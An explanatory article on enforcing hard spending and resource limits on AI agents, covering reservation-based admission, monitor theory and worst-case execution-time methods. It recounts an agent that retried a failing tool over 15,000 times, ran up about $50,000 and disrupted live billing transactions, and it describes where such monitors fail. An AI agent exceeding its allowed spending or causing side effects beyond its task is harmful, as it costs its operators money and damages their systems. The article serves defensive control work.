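# Enforcing resource limits on AI agents when costs are only estimated in advance

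## What is a hard limit on an AI agent, and why is the cost known only afterward?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose again. The loop runs until the model finishes the task or something stops it. Each turn uses computing time and usually money, and it can also cause harm, since an agent with the right permissions can delete files or move funds. A hard limit is a cap on the total of any one of these that the agent never exceeds as long as certain stated assumptions hold. Hard limits are difficult to build because whoever allows or refuses an action has to decide before it runs, and its cost is known only afterward.

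In a 2026 case, an agent at a financial-services company ran up a bill of about $50,000 in under an hour. The company had set it to reconcile anomalies in an accounting ledger, where it came upon a corrupted null value (a marker for an empty field). The formatting tool it called to handle the record failed, but the agent kept trying to correct the entry and made more than 15,000 calls to paid services. No attacker was involved. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) traces the case through a news story, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), to *AI risk and resilience* (Mandiant, 2026), a report from Google Cloud's security arm.

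Those figures work out to roughly $3 a call, at least four calls a second, and more than $800 a minute. A single $3 call might not look alarming, but a $500 budget checked before every call would have ended the episode after about 150 calls, inside the first minute. Churchill argues for this kind of check, a cap on the rate of calls, and a rule that an agent stops and asks a person when it meets an error it cannot resolve. But the agent could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions. A spending cap would have limited that damage only incidentally, because 150 calls are enough to corrupt billing records.

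### Actions, tokens and the bill

An action is any single step that uses a resource, such as a call to the language model or a tool call. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, and the software around it queries a database, runs a script or buys a ticket. Many tool calls go through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, often for a fee.

Providers charge for most model calls by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Input tokens cover everything the caller sends. For an agent, this includes its instructions, tool descriptions, any documents, and usually the history of the task so far. Because the agent resends that history each turn, the input tends to grow as the task goes on. The caller can count input tokens before sending them, but an exact count requires the provider's own method of splitting text into tokens.

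Cached tokens are input that the provider has recently processed and kept. Providers typically charge less for them, and some charge extra for storing them. A caller cannot be sure that the stored copy will still be there, so a cautious estimate leaves out the discount and includes the surcharge.

Output tokens are the text the model writes, and each usually costs more than an input token. Nobody knows how many there will be until the model stops writing, but the caller can set a maximum.

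Some models produce intermediate text, called reasoning tokens, before they answer. Providers bill for these tokens even when the caller never sees them. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), an independent researcher's study of overspending by agents, excludes reasoning models from its main guarantee because, according to Khan, the caller's maximum for output does not limit the hidden reasoning. An operator then depends on the provider's separate controls over reasoning and a reserve set by trial and error. Khan reports first attempts at that reserve that were wrong by a factor of ten.

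### One action from proposal to settlement

A budget system needs an estimator, which predicts an action's cost before the action runs; an enforcer, which allows, refuses or stops the action; and a meter, which measures the cost during or after it. The enforcer has to be outside the agent, because the model may fail to follow an instruction to spend no more than $10.

The budget *B* is the total that the agent may use. An action's actual cost *c* is what it uses, whether or not the meter records it correctly. Its upper bound *u* is an estimate that *c* cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold. Subscripts number the actions, so *u*₁ and *c*₁ belong to the first.

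Suppose *B* is $1.00, and the agent has spent nothing yet and is about to call a model to summarize a log file. Input tokens cost $3 per million and output tokens cost $15 per million (round numbers for illustration).

At the *proposal* stage, the agent specifies the action and its contents, here a request with 4,000 input tokens and at most 2,000 output tokens. Nothing has been spent yet, but the request sets many of the factors that will determine the cost. At the *estimate* stage, the estimator calculates the worst-case cost, *u*. The input costs 1.2 cents and the longest permitted output costs 3 cents, so *u* is 4.2 cents.

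*Admission* is the enforcer's decision whether to allow an action. The enforcer adds up the costs already settled, the sums set aside for actions still in progress, and the new *u*, and allows the action only if the total is no more than *B*. Here the total is within *B*, so the enforcer makes a reservation, setting aside 4.2 cents that nothing else can use. The agent has 95.8 cents left to commit. If it had only 3 cents left before this action, the enforcer would have refused.

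At *dispatch*, the caller sends the request. From then on the provider may charge for it, even if the reply is lost on the way back. During *execution*, the actual cost accumulates token by token. If the provider streams the reply, the caller can watch it grow but can't see the hidden reasoning or what a remote tool does.

Suppose the model stops after 300 tokens. At *measurement*, the provider reports 4,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, so *c* is 1.65 cents. This is the caller's first figure for the whole cost, and it comes from the provider. At *settlement*, the enforcer replaces the reservation with the measured cost and returns the remaining 2.55 cents, which leaves 98.35 cents. The over-reservation, the ratio of the amount reserved to the actual cost, is about 2.5.

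The ratio matters most near the end of a budget. The agent with 3 cents left could have afforded this summary, which cost 1.65 cents, but a careful enforcer would have rejected it because no one could know in advance that the model would stop at 300 tokens.

Model calls are the simple case, since their prices are public and the usage report normally comes back with the answer. The cost of a tool call can depend on data nobody has looked at yet, such as the number of rows a query has to scan. The call may also start another agent that incurs its own costs. Cost data can also arrive long after the call has run. On Amazon's cloud, according to InfoQ (2026), the activity log records a call within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later. With a day's delay, the accounting agent's first charge would have become visible long after it had incurred the last one.

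### Hard and soft limits, overrun and overshoot

In the notation above, a limit is hard if *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … never exceeds *B* while the stated assumptions hold. Reserving *u* before each action achieves this if every *u* is an upper bound on the action's cost. A soft limit only warns, slows the agent down or asks a person what to do. Most spending alerts are soft limits, even when they are worded as firm ones.

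A soft limit's usefulness depends on how much time it leaves to respond. By InfoQ's figures, an alert based on the activity log arrives nearly a day earlier than one based on the bill, which is early enough to catch a forgotten server. With the accounting agent, a warning that took five minutes to reach someone would have arrived after more than $4,000 in charges.

An overrun occurs when one action costs more than its estimate, and an overshoot occurs when total spending exceeds the budget. Either can happen without the other. If an agent has a budget of $10 and its first action is estimated at $1 but costs $3, that is an overrun, but the total is still within budget. An overshoot can happen without an overrun if the enforcer checks only whether the agent has already spent its $10. When the agent has spent $9.90, this enforcer allows another action estimated at $1. The action costs exactly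 $1, bringing the total to $10.90. Better estimates would not prevent this overshoot, because the enforcer never compares the estimate with the remaining budget.

### Compute, money and side effects

The arithmetic treats costs as numbers that can be added together, which suits some resources better than others. For budgeting purposes, a side effect is a change that an agent makes to the world beyond what its task required. Correcting a ledger entry was part of the accounting agent's job, but disrupting live transactions was a side effect.

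| Resource | Can use stop midway? | Can someone undo it? | Does it have a unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, by ending the process | No, the time is gone | Yes: tokens, processor-seconds |
| Money | For a metered service, often; for a purchase, no | Sometimes, if the seller gives a refund | Yes: currency |
| Side effects | Sometimes, but half a change may be worse than a whole one | A backup restores a file; nothing recalls an email that someone has read | No common unit |

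Poor estimates do the least harm with compute, because the enforcer can still cut off an action that runs past its estimate. Some work may be left unfinished, but the limit need not be broken. This works only partly for money. A caller can cancel a model's reply halfway to stop further charges, but Khan notes that a canceled reply may arrive without its final usage report, so the caller doesn't know how much it owes.

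Many side effects can't be prevented once an action has been admitted. An email, for example, can't be partly sent. It is also unclear what to subtract from *B*, since a deleted file and a disrupted payment have no common unit of measurement. Someone also has to decide which changes the task required, and reasonable people might disagree.

### Khan's catalog of incidents

The accounting agent is a single, secondhand case. The broadest public evidence that such failures recur is a catalog Khan compiled from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code and bug reports. It has 110 entries from 2023 to April 2026, covering 21 projects that developers use to build or run agents. Khan counts 63 as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an actual cost problem. In another 28, a maintainer acknowledged that a budget feature was missing or broken. Of the rest, 14 are requests for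 such a feature and 5 are borderline. Khan calls all of this "budget overrun", but in the terms used above, the incidents are overshoots or spending with no budget at all.

To collect them, Khan selected popular GitHub projects (at least 1,000 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks) that either offered a budget setting or had a recorded report of runaway spending. Khan then searched their bug reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". The first search returned about 950 candidates, and 76 remained after a language model and then a human screened them. A second search, done by hand, added 33, and later additions and corrections brought the total to 110.

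Retry loops, in which an agent repeats a failing step as the accounting agent did, are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries across 12 frameworks. Failures to observe costs are second, with 22. Growth of the context (the text sent to the model at each turn) accounts for 13 entries, and a group that Khan labels storage amplification accounts for another 13. In 12 entries the framework had no working overall budget, and in 11 the problem arose when an agent delegated work to other agents. The largest single call came from a component meant to observe an agent's work, which sent up to 2 million tokens to a model.

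The largest loss in the catalog is one user's, at about $2,150, and it dominates the money total. Another user lost $235 in four days to a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The accounting agent's bill was more than twenty times the catalog's maximum, so the catalog is a poor guide to how large losses can get. The likely reason is that Khan used public bug reports on open-source projects, which come largely from individual developers. A bank with a $50,000 problem has little reason to post it there.

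Khan says clearly that the catalog does not show how often these failures happen. The search picked projects partly because they had such failures, and nobody counted the runs that went well. A smaller check of 20 projects, chosen by popularity without the budget keywords, found qualifying reports in 12, though only one person classified the reports and a project with one report counted the same as one with thirty. Khan also notes that the catalog contains no case in which someone prevented an overrun before any user had paid. The absence of such cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because people have no reason to file a bug report when a limit works.

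The counts by mechanism are also uncertain. Two people sorted the 110 entries independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed well on cost observability (0.78) but much less on most other categories, so another pair of raters might find a smaller lead for retry loops, or none. The study's better-known kappa, 0.837, is for a different classification, which sorts entries into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests. Under that classification, 82 of the 110 entries are bugs. The count of 63 confirmed incidents comes from a separate editorial grouping that the two raters did not score, and Khan warns that its boundary with feature requests depends on convention.

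## When can a limit be guaranteed?

The simplest way to enforce a budget is to start each action only if the agent's recorded spending is below *B*. This rule needs no estimates, but total spending can exceed *B* by an amount that is easy to calculate.

Let *m* be the most any single action can cost, and suppose actions run one at a time. The recorded total is below *B* when the last action starts, and that action adds at most *m*, so the final total is below *B* + *m*. If *k* actions can run at once, up to *k* − 1 others may still be running when the last one starts, with their costs not yet recorded. Together with the last action, they add at most *km*, so the final total is below *B* + *km*.

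Suppose the budget is 100, each action costs at most 12, and up to three actions can run at once. If the recorded total is 99.99 and nothing is running, the enforcer can start three actions in quick succession, because the recorded total is still 99.99 each time it checks. If each action costs 12, the total reaches 135.99. With finer units of cost, it could get even closer to 136.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*, use a one-at-a-time version of this rule in a system that picks a language model for each incoming task. A call may start whenever any budget remains, and service ends after the first call that brings spending to *B* or beyond. That last call can be expensive because reply lengths are heavy-tailed (most are moderate, but very long ones occur often enough to matter). One of the models they mention can write up to 128,000 tokens in a reply, which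 would cost $1.92 at the earlier example's price of $15 per million tokens, almost twice that example's whole budget. Overspending does little harm to their objective, which is to solve as many tasks as possible before service stops, and they count the last reply even if it crosses the limit, but it would matter to an operator with exactly *B* in the account.

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, also add up an agent's consumption after each action and halt the agent once it has used too much. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the enforcer stopped it. Ye and Tan count this as evidence that enforcement works, but the agent had already exceeded its budget by 40 percent, so the budget was not a hard limit. They acknowledge that checks between calls cannot keep a single large call within the budget.

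Lowering the threshold to *B* − *km* fixes the rule. If the enforcer starts an action only when recorded spending is at or below this threshold, the total cannot pass *B*. In the example, the enforcer would start nothing once recorded spending passes 64. The remaining budget then goes unused even if nothing else is running and the next action could cost at most 2.

### Reserving an upper bound

A reservation ties up money only for actions that are actually running. With *S* for the total of settled costs and *R* for the total of current reservations, the admission rule for an action with upper bound *u* is

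*S* + *R* + *u* ≤ *B*.

The total then stays within *B* because the sum *S* + *R* never exceeds *B*. The sum starts at zero. Admitting an action raises it by *u*, which the rule allows only if the result is at most *B*. Settling an action removes its *u* from *R* and adds its actual cost *c* to *S*. Because *c* ≤ *u*, the sum stays the same or falls. At any moment, the agent has spent *S* plus whatever the running actions have used so far. This total is at most *S* + *R*.

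If settled use is 80 and three actions are waiting, each with an upper bound of 12, the enforcer admits one and holds back the other two. This raises the committed total to 92. If the first action then uses 3, settlement lowers the total to 83, and a second can start.

The proof treats checking and reserving as a single step. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer that runs agents, distinguishes a reservation from a "preflight" check, which rejects an action that would exceed the limit but sets nothing aside. With 88 units already used, three actions that need 12 each could all pass a preflight check and bring the total to 124.

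Khan proves the same bound for model calls under five conditions. The estimate must cover every input token that the provider bills, the provider must respect the caller's output limit, prices must not rise during the session, the charge used for settlement must be no lower than the real bill, and the budget must be small enough for the computer's arithmetic to handle. The settlement condition is needed only because settlement returns unused money, so an enforcer that never returns it can drop the condition, but it uses up the budget sooner.

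The bound also holds when agents hand parts of their budgets to other agents. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that the whole group stays within the original budget if each agent's own spending, plus the budgets it gives away, fits within what it received. The proof works down the tree of agents one level at a time. It assumes that each agent's own spending obeys its budget, so each agent still needs something like reservation to enforce this.

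An enforcer can also choose *u* to fit the remaining budget. *MeterRouter* (2026), a system that assigns models to a group of cooperating agents, converts that budget into a maximum number of output tokens for the next call. In the earlier example, a careful enforcer had to refuse the log summary when the agent had only 3 cents left. The 4,000 input tokens cost 1.2 cents, and the other 1.8 cents pay for 1,200 output tokens. Lowering the maximum from 2,000 to 1,200 would have let the enforcer admit the call, and the 300-token summary would have fitted. Because a lower maximum can cut off a long reply, *MeterRouter* also sets a minimum reply length and makes no call if the budget cannot cover it.

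### Actions with no upper bound

Everything so far relies on a finite *u*. Engineers of real-time systems put great effort into finding the equivalent bound for a program, its worst-case execution time. Some agent actions may have no finite bound, such as a tool call that starts another agent that can make its own calls.

If an action's cost has no finite bound, nobody can stop the action once it starts, and the agent's owner has to pay the full cost, then admitting the action could push the total past *B*, however much budget remains. To guarantee the limit, the enforcer must refuse the action, even if the budget is a million dollars and the action usually costs a cent. The same is true if the cost has a bound that nobody knows, because the enforcer can't use it.

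A similar argument shows that reservation refuses no more actions than necessary, as long as the bounds are tight. If *S* + *R* + *u* is more than *B*, and all the running actions could cost their full bounds together, then admitting one more could break the limit. An enforcer could safely admit more only with extra information, such as that two running searches draw on the same quota and so can't both be expensive.

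The refusal also assumes that nobody can stop the action and that the owner pays. If either assumption is false, there is another way to guarantee the limit.

If the enforcer can stop an action partway, it doesn't need an upper bound on the action's total resource use. It only needs an upper bound, *q*, on the amount that can be used between one check and the next and then during shutdown. The enforcer stops everything once the meter reads *B* − *q* or more, where *B* is the limit. At the last check that let the work continue, the meter read less than *B* − *q*, and at most *q* was used afterward, so the total stays below *B*.

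Suppose an action can use at most 0.5 units of the budget per second, the enforcer checks every two seconds, and shutting down takes up to four seconds. The action can use up to 3 units during those six seconds, so *q* is 3, and with a budget of 100 the enforcer stops the action at 97. With three such actions running at once, *q* is 9 and the stopping point is 91. If each action could use up to 12 units in total, reservation would have to set aside 12 for one action and 36 for three. Stopping actions partway requires a smaller margin but leaves unfinished work, which may be worth nothing.

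Any delay in the meter adds to *q*. At the accounting agent's rate of more than $800 a minute, a day's delay would have added over $1.1 million to *q*, so an enforcer with any ordinary budget could not have let the agent start. Stopping an agent also doesn't help with a cost that arrives all at once, such as the price of a plane ticket.

The other way is to make the supplier bear any excess, which caps the buyer's cost however much work the task takes. A translation service that charges $5 a document may need ten attempts at a hard one, but the buyer still pays $5. The supplier will presumably charge for taking on this uncertainty. Ethereum, a blockchain that charges for computation, also caps the cost in advance by having the sender of each transaction set a maximum fee.

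A prepaid balance gives this protection only if the supplier cannot bill beyond it. Khan describes a payment service, ATXP, that rejects an agent's requests once its wallet is empty. If the last request can cost more than the remaining balance and the owner owes the difference, spending can still exceed the limit by up to the cost of one action. This protection also covers only monetary costs. If a supplier deletes a customer's only copy of a file, it can pay compensation, but the customer still loses the file.

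### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists studied limits of this kind long before language-model agents existed, in the theory of programs that monitor other programs. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that check each step of a program just before it happens and halt the program if the step would break a policy. Schneider showed that, because such a monitor can't see future steps, it can enforce only safety properties, meaning policies whose violations each happen at a definite point and can't be repaired later. "The total never passes *B*" is a safety property, because a later refund doesn't change the fact that the total passed *B*. "The agent eventually finishes its task" is not, because an agent that hasn't finished yet might still do so. A monitor can therefore cap what an agent spends, but it can't guarantee that the agent finishes its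 task.

Some safety properties are unenforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can detect a missed deadline but cannot prevent it, because halting the program does not stop time. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) builds this distinction into the theory by dividing events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. Apart from some technical conditions, a policy is enforceable if the monitor can always prevent the event that would break it. The paper's example is a ban on logging in for three units of time after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the passing of time, but it can block the login, so the ban is enforceable. A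 requirement that every request lead to a delivery within three units of time is not enforceable, because it is broken by a tick of the clock, which the monitor can't prevent.

In a budget system, the enforcer can prevent an action from starting, but it can only observe the cost that follows. Suppose an agent has spent 95 of a budget of 100, and its next call could cost up to 12. If the enforcer allows the call and it costs 7, the total reaches 102, and the enforcer can only record the overrun. The policy "the total never exceeds the budget *B*" therefore can't be enforced exactly as stated. The enforcer can instead enforce a stricter policy of starting an action only if the upper bound on its cost fits within the remaining budget. This policy is enforceable because only starting an action can violate it, and the enforcer controls which actions start.

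Schneider pointed out that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, but rules out some behavior that the looser one allows. Reservation works this way. If an action's cost has no upper bound, the action can't be stopped, and no one else will cover the excess, the only policy strict enough to guarantee the limit is a ban on that action.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) calls a monitor sound if everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent if it leaves alone any behavior that would have obeyed the policy anyway. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that blocks everything is sound. The paper calls enforcement that guarantees only soundness "conservative". Reservation is conservative in this sense because it can refuse work that would have stayed within the limit, as it did with the log summary.

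Ligatti and colleagues also describe edit automata, monitors that can do more than halt a program. They can suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert other actions. Suppressing single actions suits agents, since one expensive request is a poor reason to shut an agent down. An edit automaton can also delay an action until later events show that it is harmless. But delaying a model call does not reveal its cost, which is known only when the call runs.

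An enforcer can be both sound and transparent when the request includes the cost. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to agents that use tools and gives the example of a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient. Every transfer request includes the amount, so the enforcer can add it to what the recipient has already received that day and block exactly those transfers that would exceed the cap. A service whose cost is unpredictable can be handled the same way if the supplier charges a fixed price.

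### Limits that hold with high probability

Often nobody has a true upper bound on an action's cost, only an estimate that the actual cost seldom exceeds. The guarantee is then only probabilistic, and small chances of an overrun add up over a long run. If each action has a 0.1 percent chance of an overrun and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one overrun in 200 actions is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent. Ray gives the general formula for the chance of at least one failure as 1 − (1 − β)^*H*, for *H* steps that each fail with probability β.

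Overruns may not be independent, because a single cause, such as a price increase, can push many actions over their estimates. If 200 actions each had a 0.1 percent chance of overrunning and always overran together, the chance of any overrun would be only 0.1 percent, but all 200 would overrun at once. Whether or not the overruns are independent, the chance of at least one is at most 200 times 0.1 percent, or 20 percent. This is called the union bound, and it also implies that keeping each action's chance of overrunning to 0.005 percent is enough to keep the chance of any overrun in 200 actions to at most 1 percent.

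An operator needs a lot of data to show that the chance of an overrun is as low as 0.005 percent. Suppose the operator uses the highest cost among *n* past actions as the estimate for the next one. If the next action is similar enough to the past ones that each of the *n* + 1 is equally likely to be the most expensive, the chance of an overrun is 1/(*n* + 1). Reaching 0.005 percent therefore takes 19,999 past actions. The calculation also stops being valid once the agent moves to a different kind of task.

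Ray's experiments show the same problem on a small scale. Ray calibrated 23 language-model judges, which decide whether an agent's proposed action breaks a rule, to miss no more than 5 percent of violations. Every judge ended up blocking everything, because the sample was too small for any other result. This calibration method needs at least 19 examples of violations to certify 5 percent, however good the judge is. Ray had 35 and split them in half, which left at most 18 for calibration.

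But an overrun breaks the limit only if the excess is larger than the uncommitted budget, *B* − *S* − *R*. So if reservation is otherwise sound, the chance of breaking the limit is at most 18 percent.

The real chance lies further below that ceiling when the agent leaves more of its budget unspent. An agent that finishes its task at half the budget can absorb a large overrun, but one that keeps going until the enforcer refuses it will take its last actions with little uncommitted money, when even a small overrun could break the limit. The operator can protect against this by withholding part of the budget from the agent.

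### The price in refused work

A hard limit blocks some actions that would have fitted within the budget. A problem from the mathematics of scheduling gives an idea of how much value can be lost this way. In *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008) imagine filling a knapsack of fixed capacity with items of known value. Each item's size is random and becomes known only once the item is in the knapsack. The first item that overflows earns nothing and ends the packing. For an agent, the capacity is the budget and the items are actions.

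Dean and colleagues compare fixed policies, which set the order of the items in advance, with adaptive policies, which choose each item after seeing how much room the earlier ones took. They prove that the best fixed policy always achieves, on average, at least a quarter of the value of the best adaptive policy. They also give an example in which the adaptive policy does better by a factor close to 5/4, so the largest possible ratio between the two is between 5/4 and 4.

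In another of their examples, the capacity is 1 and there are three items worth 1 each. Item A has size 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability, B always has size 0.8, and C has size 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability. A best fixed order is A, B, C, which gives an average value of 1.5. The best adaptive policy also begins with A, then tries B if A took 0.2 or C if A took 0.6, which gives an average value of 1.75.

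Both policies risk an overflow, which a hard limit forbids. Under a hard limit, an item can be added only if its largest possible size fits, and the same three items then yield less value.

| Policy | Can an item overflow? | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the largest size, never return the remainder | No | 1.00 |
| Reserve the largest size, return the remainder | No | 1.50 |
| Fixed order | Yes | 1.50 |
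| Adaptive order | Yes | 1.75 |

If reservations are permanent, A takes up 0.6 and nothing else fits. If the enforcer returns the remainder, B fits whenever A turns out small. Settlement therefore adds half an item on average here, and the hard limit allows a quarter of an item fewer on average than the best adaptive policy.

The loss can be far larger. Dean and colleagues also describe a set of items worth 1 each, all equally likely to take up no room or slightly more than the whole knapsack. With 100 of these, someone who knew the sizes in advance would pack about 50. Without that knowledge, the best adaptive policy earns at most 1 on average, because an oversized item soon ends the packing. Under a hard limit, no item can be packed, since any of them might be too big.

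An agent whose calls usually use few resources but occasionally use far too many is in a similar position. In this model, where an overflow loses only the last item, choosing the order of actions adaptively can gain the agent at most a factor of four over the best fixed order. The gain from knowing resource use more accurately has no such limit. *Adaptivity in the stochastic blackjack knapsack problem* (2014) covers a stricter model, in which an overflow forfeits everything packed so far. The proven upper bound on the gain from adapting is higher there, at a factor of 11.66, or 8 when item sizes follow a simple two-valued distribution, though the true worst case may be lower.

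Qin and colleagues found that whether an agent on a tight budget should prefer actions with predictable costs depends on how much work is waiting. They worked out the best choice between a model with risky costs and a predictable one that normally costs more. With the budget fixed and the number of remaining tasks rising, the best first choice can switch from the risky model to the predictable one and then back. Predictable calls prevent one very expensive reply from using up the money for later tasks. But when many tasks are waiting, the predictable model's higher usual price uses up money that could have paid for more of them.

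Logs of unrestricted runs are also a poor guide to how much work an enforcer will refuse, because a refusal changes what the agent does next. It may request a call that uses fewer resources, split the task up or give up. Ray proves that such logs cannot, in general, show how a system will perform once blocking begins. One of Ray's experiments ran the same 389 tasks with and without a safety gate. In that experiment, 34 attacks on the agent succeeded only without the gate, and 5 only with it. The reservation proof covers every possible sequence of requests, so the limit holds whatever the agent does after a refusal. But an operator has to run the agent with the enforcer on to find out how much work the limit prevents.

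## How do real-time systems bound a task's cost before admitting it?

Reservation needs an upper bound on the cost of each action. Real-time systems are computers that have to deliver results by fixed deadlines, and their engineers have spent decades finding such bounds for processor time. For example, when an engine runs at 6,000 revolutions per minute, its crankshaft turns once every 10 milliseconds, and the engine controller has to calculate the fuel for each turn before that turn begins. If the calculation usually takes 4 milliseconds but occasionally takes 12, the fuel command will sometimes be late, even if the average time is short. In a flight controller, a late command can endanger the aircraft. Designers therefore want to know a program's worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest it can take on given hardware, but in practice they settle for a safe upper bound on it.

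No tool can, for every program and input, either bound the running time or correctly report that no bound exists. A bound exists exactly when the program eventually stops, so such a tool would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program stops on a given input. Mathematicians have proved this problem unsolvable.

Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues (2008) explain in *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* that real-time programmers avoid this obstacle by restricting what they write. Every loop has a maximum number of passes, and recursion is either forbidden or limited to a fixed depth. Such a program always stops, but its longest run can still be hard to find. Engineers could time that run if they knew which input and starting conditions caused it, but they usually don't, and there are too many combinations to try them all.

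### Static analysis

Static analysis calculates a bound from the program's code without running it. A tool maps the possible paths through the program and works out how often each loop can repeat. Where the tool can't find a limit, an engineer supplies one. The tool then uses a model of the processor to bound the time that each block of instructions takes. Finally, it looks for the most expensive path by maximizing

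*x*₁*t*₁ + *x*₂*t*₂ + …,

where each *t* is the time bound for one block and each *x* is the number of times that block runs. The map of paths and the loop limits restrict the values that the *x*'s can take.

The computed bound is safe if the model and the loop limits are correct, but it may be far too high. Suppose a loop runs 100 times. The first pass takes 20 microseconds because it fetches data from main memory, and later passes take 10 because the data is now in the cache, a small, fast memory next to the processor. The loop takes 1,010 microseconds, but an analysis that allows 20 for every pass gives a bound of 2,000. Better tools analyze the first pass separately.

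Assuming the worst at each step can also produce a bound that is too low. Wilhelm and colleagues describe a Motorola processor that predicts which way a program will branch and fetches instructions in advance. When an instruction is missing from the cache, the delay can prevent a wrong prediction that would have wasted more time, so the program finishes sooner than if the instruction had been cached. On processors with these "timing anomalies", an analysis has to follow both possibilities instead of only the one that looks worse.

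The processor model is the other weak point, because manufacturers seldom publish enough detail to build one with confidence. Comparing the model's predictions with measured times can reveal errors but cannot rule them out.

The bounds can be close when the model is good. In industrial case studies on processors without caches, Wilhelm and colleagues report bounds mostly 5 to 15 percent above measured times, though engineers often had to add many facts about the code by hand. Caches make close bounds harder to get. In a 1995 study, a cache miss took 4 processor cycles and the bounds were 20 to 30 percent too high. By 2005 a miss could take 60 to 200 cycles, and the overestimate was 30 to 50 percent even though the methods had improved greatly. That was still good enough for the aircraft industry, which used static analysis on the flight control software of the Airbus A380.

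### Measurement plus a margin

A simpler method is to run the program many times, take the longest observed time and add a safety margin. *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, 2019) gives 20 percent as a typical margin. This figure comes from industry practice and judgment, and the result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

Two space applications in the survey show why adding a fixed percentage to the longest observed run is unreliable. For software that controls a telescope's optics, researchers estimated that one run in 10¹⁵ would exceed the longest observed run by more than about 2 percent. For software that steers a rocket's thrust, they estimated that one run in a million would exceed it by more than 50 percent, and one in 10¹⁵ by more than 120 percent. A 20 percent margin would have been generous for the telescope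 software but too small for the rocket software. These figures are also statistical estimates, but an engineer who knew only the longest observed run of each program could not have told which one needed the larger margin.

Estimating a task's worst-case running time from tests assumes that the tests came close to the worst case. The estimate can be too low if they missed a slow path or an unfavorable starting state of the processor. Hybrid methods reduce the risk from missed paths by timing short stretches of code and using static analysis to combine those times for paths that nobody tested. They can still be wrong if the code that runs before a stretch makes it slower than it was in the tests.

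### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Probabilistic worst-case execution time (WCET) replaces the single bound with a curve that gives, for each running time, an upper limit on the chance that a randomly chosen run will take longer. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean put the chances of interest between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹⁵, and most of these are too small to check by counting overruns. By the rule in the previous section, the longest past run can serve as the estimate for a one-in-a-billion chance only after almost a billion runs.

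Engineers therefore turn to extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, large values. In one version, they keep only the runs above a high threshold and fit a standard formula to them. The chance that one of these runs exceeds the threshold by more than *y* is

(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. The shape has a large effect. Suppose σ is 1 millisecond and *y* is 10 milliseconds. If ξ is −0.1, the chance is zero, because the curve has a finite maximum at exactly that point. If ξ is +0.1, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. Engineers have to estimate ξ from the few longest runs in their sample, so a small error can turn a real danger into an apparent impossibility.

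*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) compares extreme value theory with a simple margin in a radar system that tracks body positions. The system's own bound is the 99.9th-percentile running time plus 5 percent. Extreme value theory, applied to 10,000 runs in each operating mode, estimated that the time exceeded by one run in a million was 0.4 to 1.3 milliseconds above that bound. The fitted shape parameters were all between −0.12 and −0.08, and negative values suggest that running time has a finite maximum. The paper still presents the bound as one that held in testing, not one that has been proven.

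Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025) point out in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* that the choice of threshold is uncertain, because no definitive rule exists for where the tail of a distribution begins. Their alternative builds on Markov's inequality, which needs only an average. The chance that a cost reaches *b* is at most the average cost divided by *b*. If calls cost 2 cents on average, at most 1 in 100 can cost $2 or more. These limits tend to be loose when rare values are very large. For one program in a self-driving system, an earlier version of the method set the time that at most one run in a thousand should exceed at about twice the longest observed. Toba and colleagues obtain tighter limits by reducing the influence of extreme values. But the inequality holds for the true average, and a sample that contains none of the rare, high-cost runs will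 give an average that is too low.

All these statistical methods need past runs that represent future ones, and Davis and Cucu-Grosjean call this requirement a key open problem. In one experiment they review, researchers removed some of a program's paths from the test data, and the estimates quickly became too low.

Extreme value theory also needs the pattern of running times to stay stable. Runs may depend on one another in some ways but not others. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026), a study of industrial inspection software, does not treat its extreme value figures as timing estimates where dependence or a poor fit makes them invalid. Even a correct curve can mislead when it is applied to several runs in a row. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean imagine a program that cycles through four paths taking about 10, 20, 30 and 40 units of time. A randomly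 chosen run has a 25 percent chance of taking more than 32 units, but a run that follows the 30-unit path is certain to, because it takes the 40-unit path.

### Programs that share a chip

The tools that Wilhelm and colleagues surveyed in 2008 handled only one processor running one program at a time. Chips now usually have several cores, which may share a cache and a connection to main memory. When they do, a program's running time also depends on the programs running on the other cores. In one avionics study that Davis and Cucu-Grosjean cite, running times on a conventional shared connection varied more than threefold with the load on the other cores.

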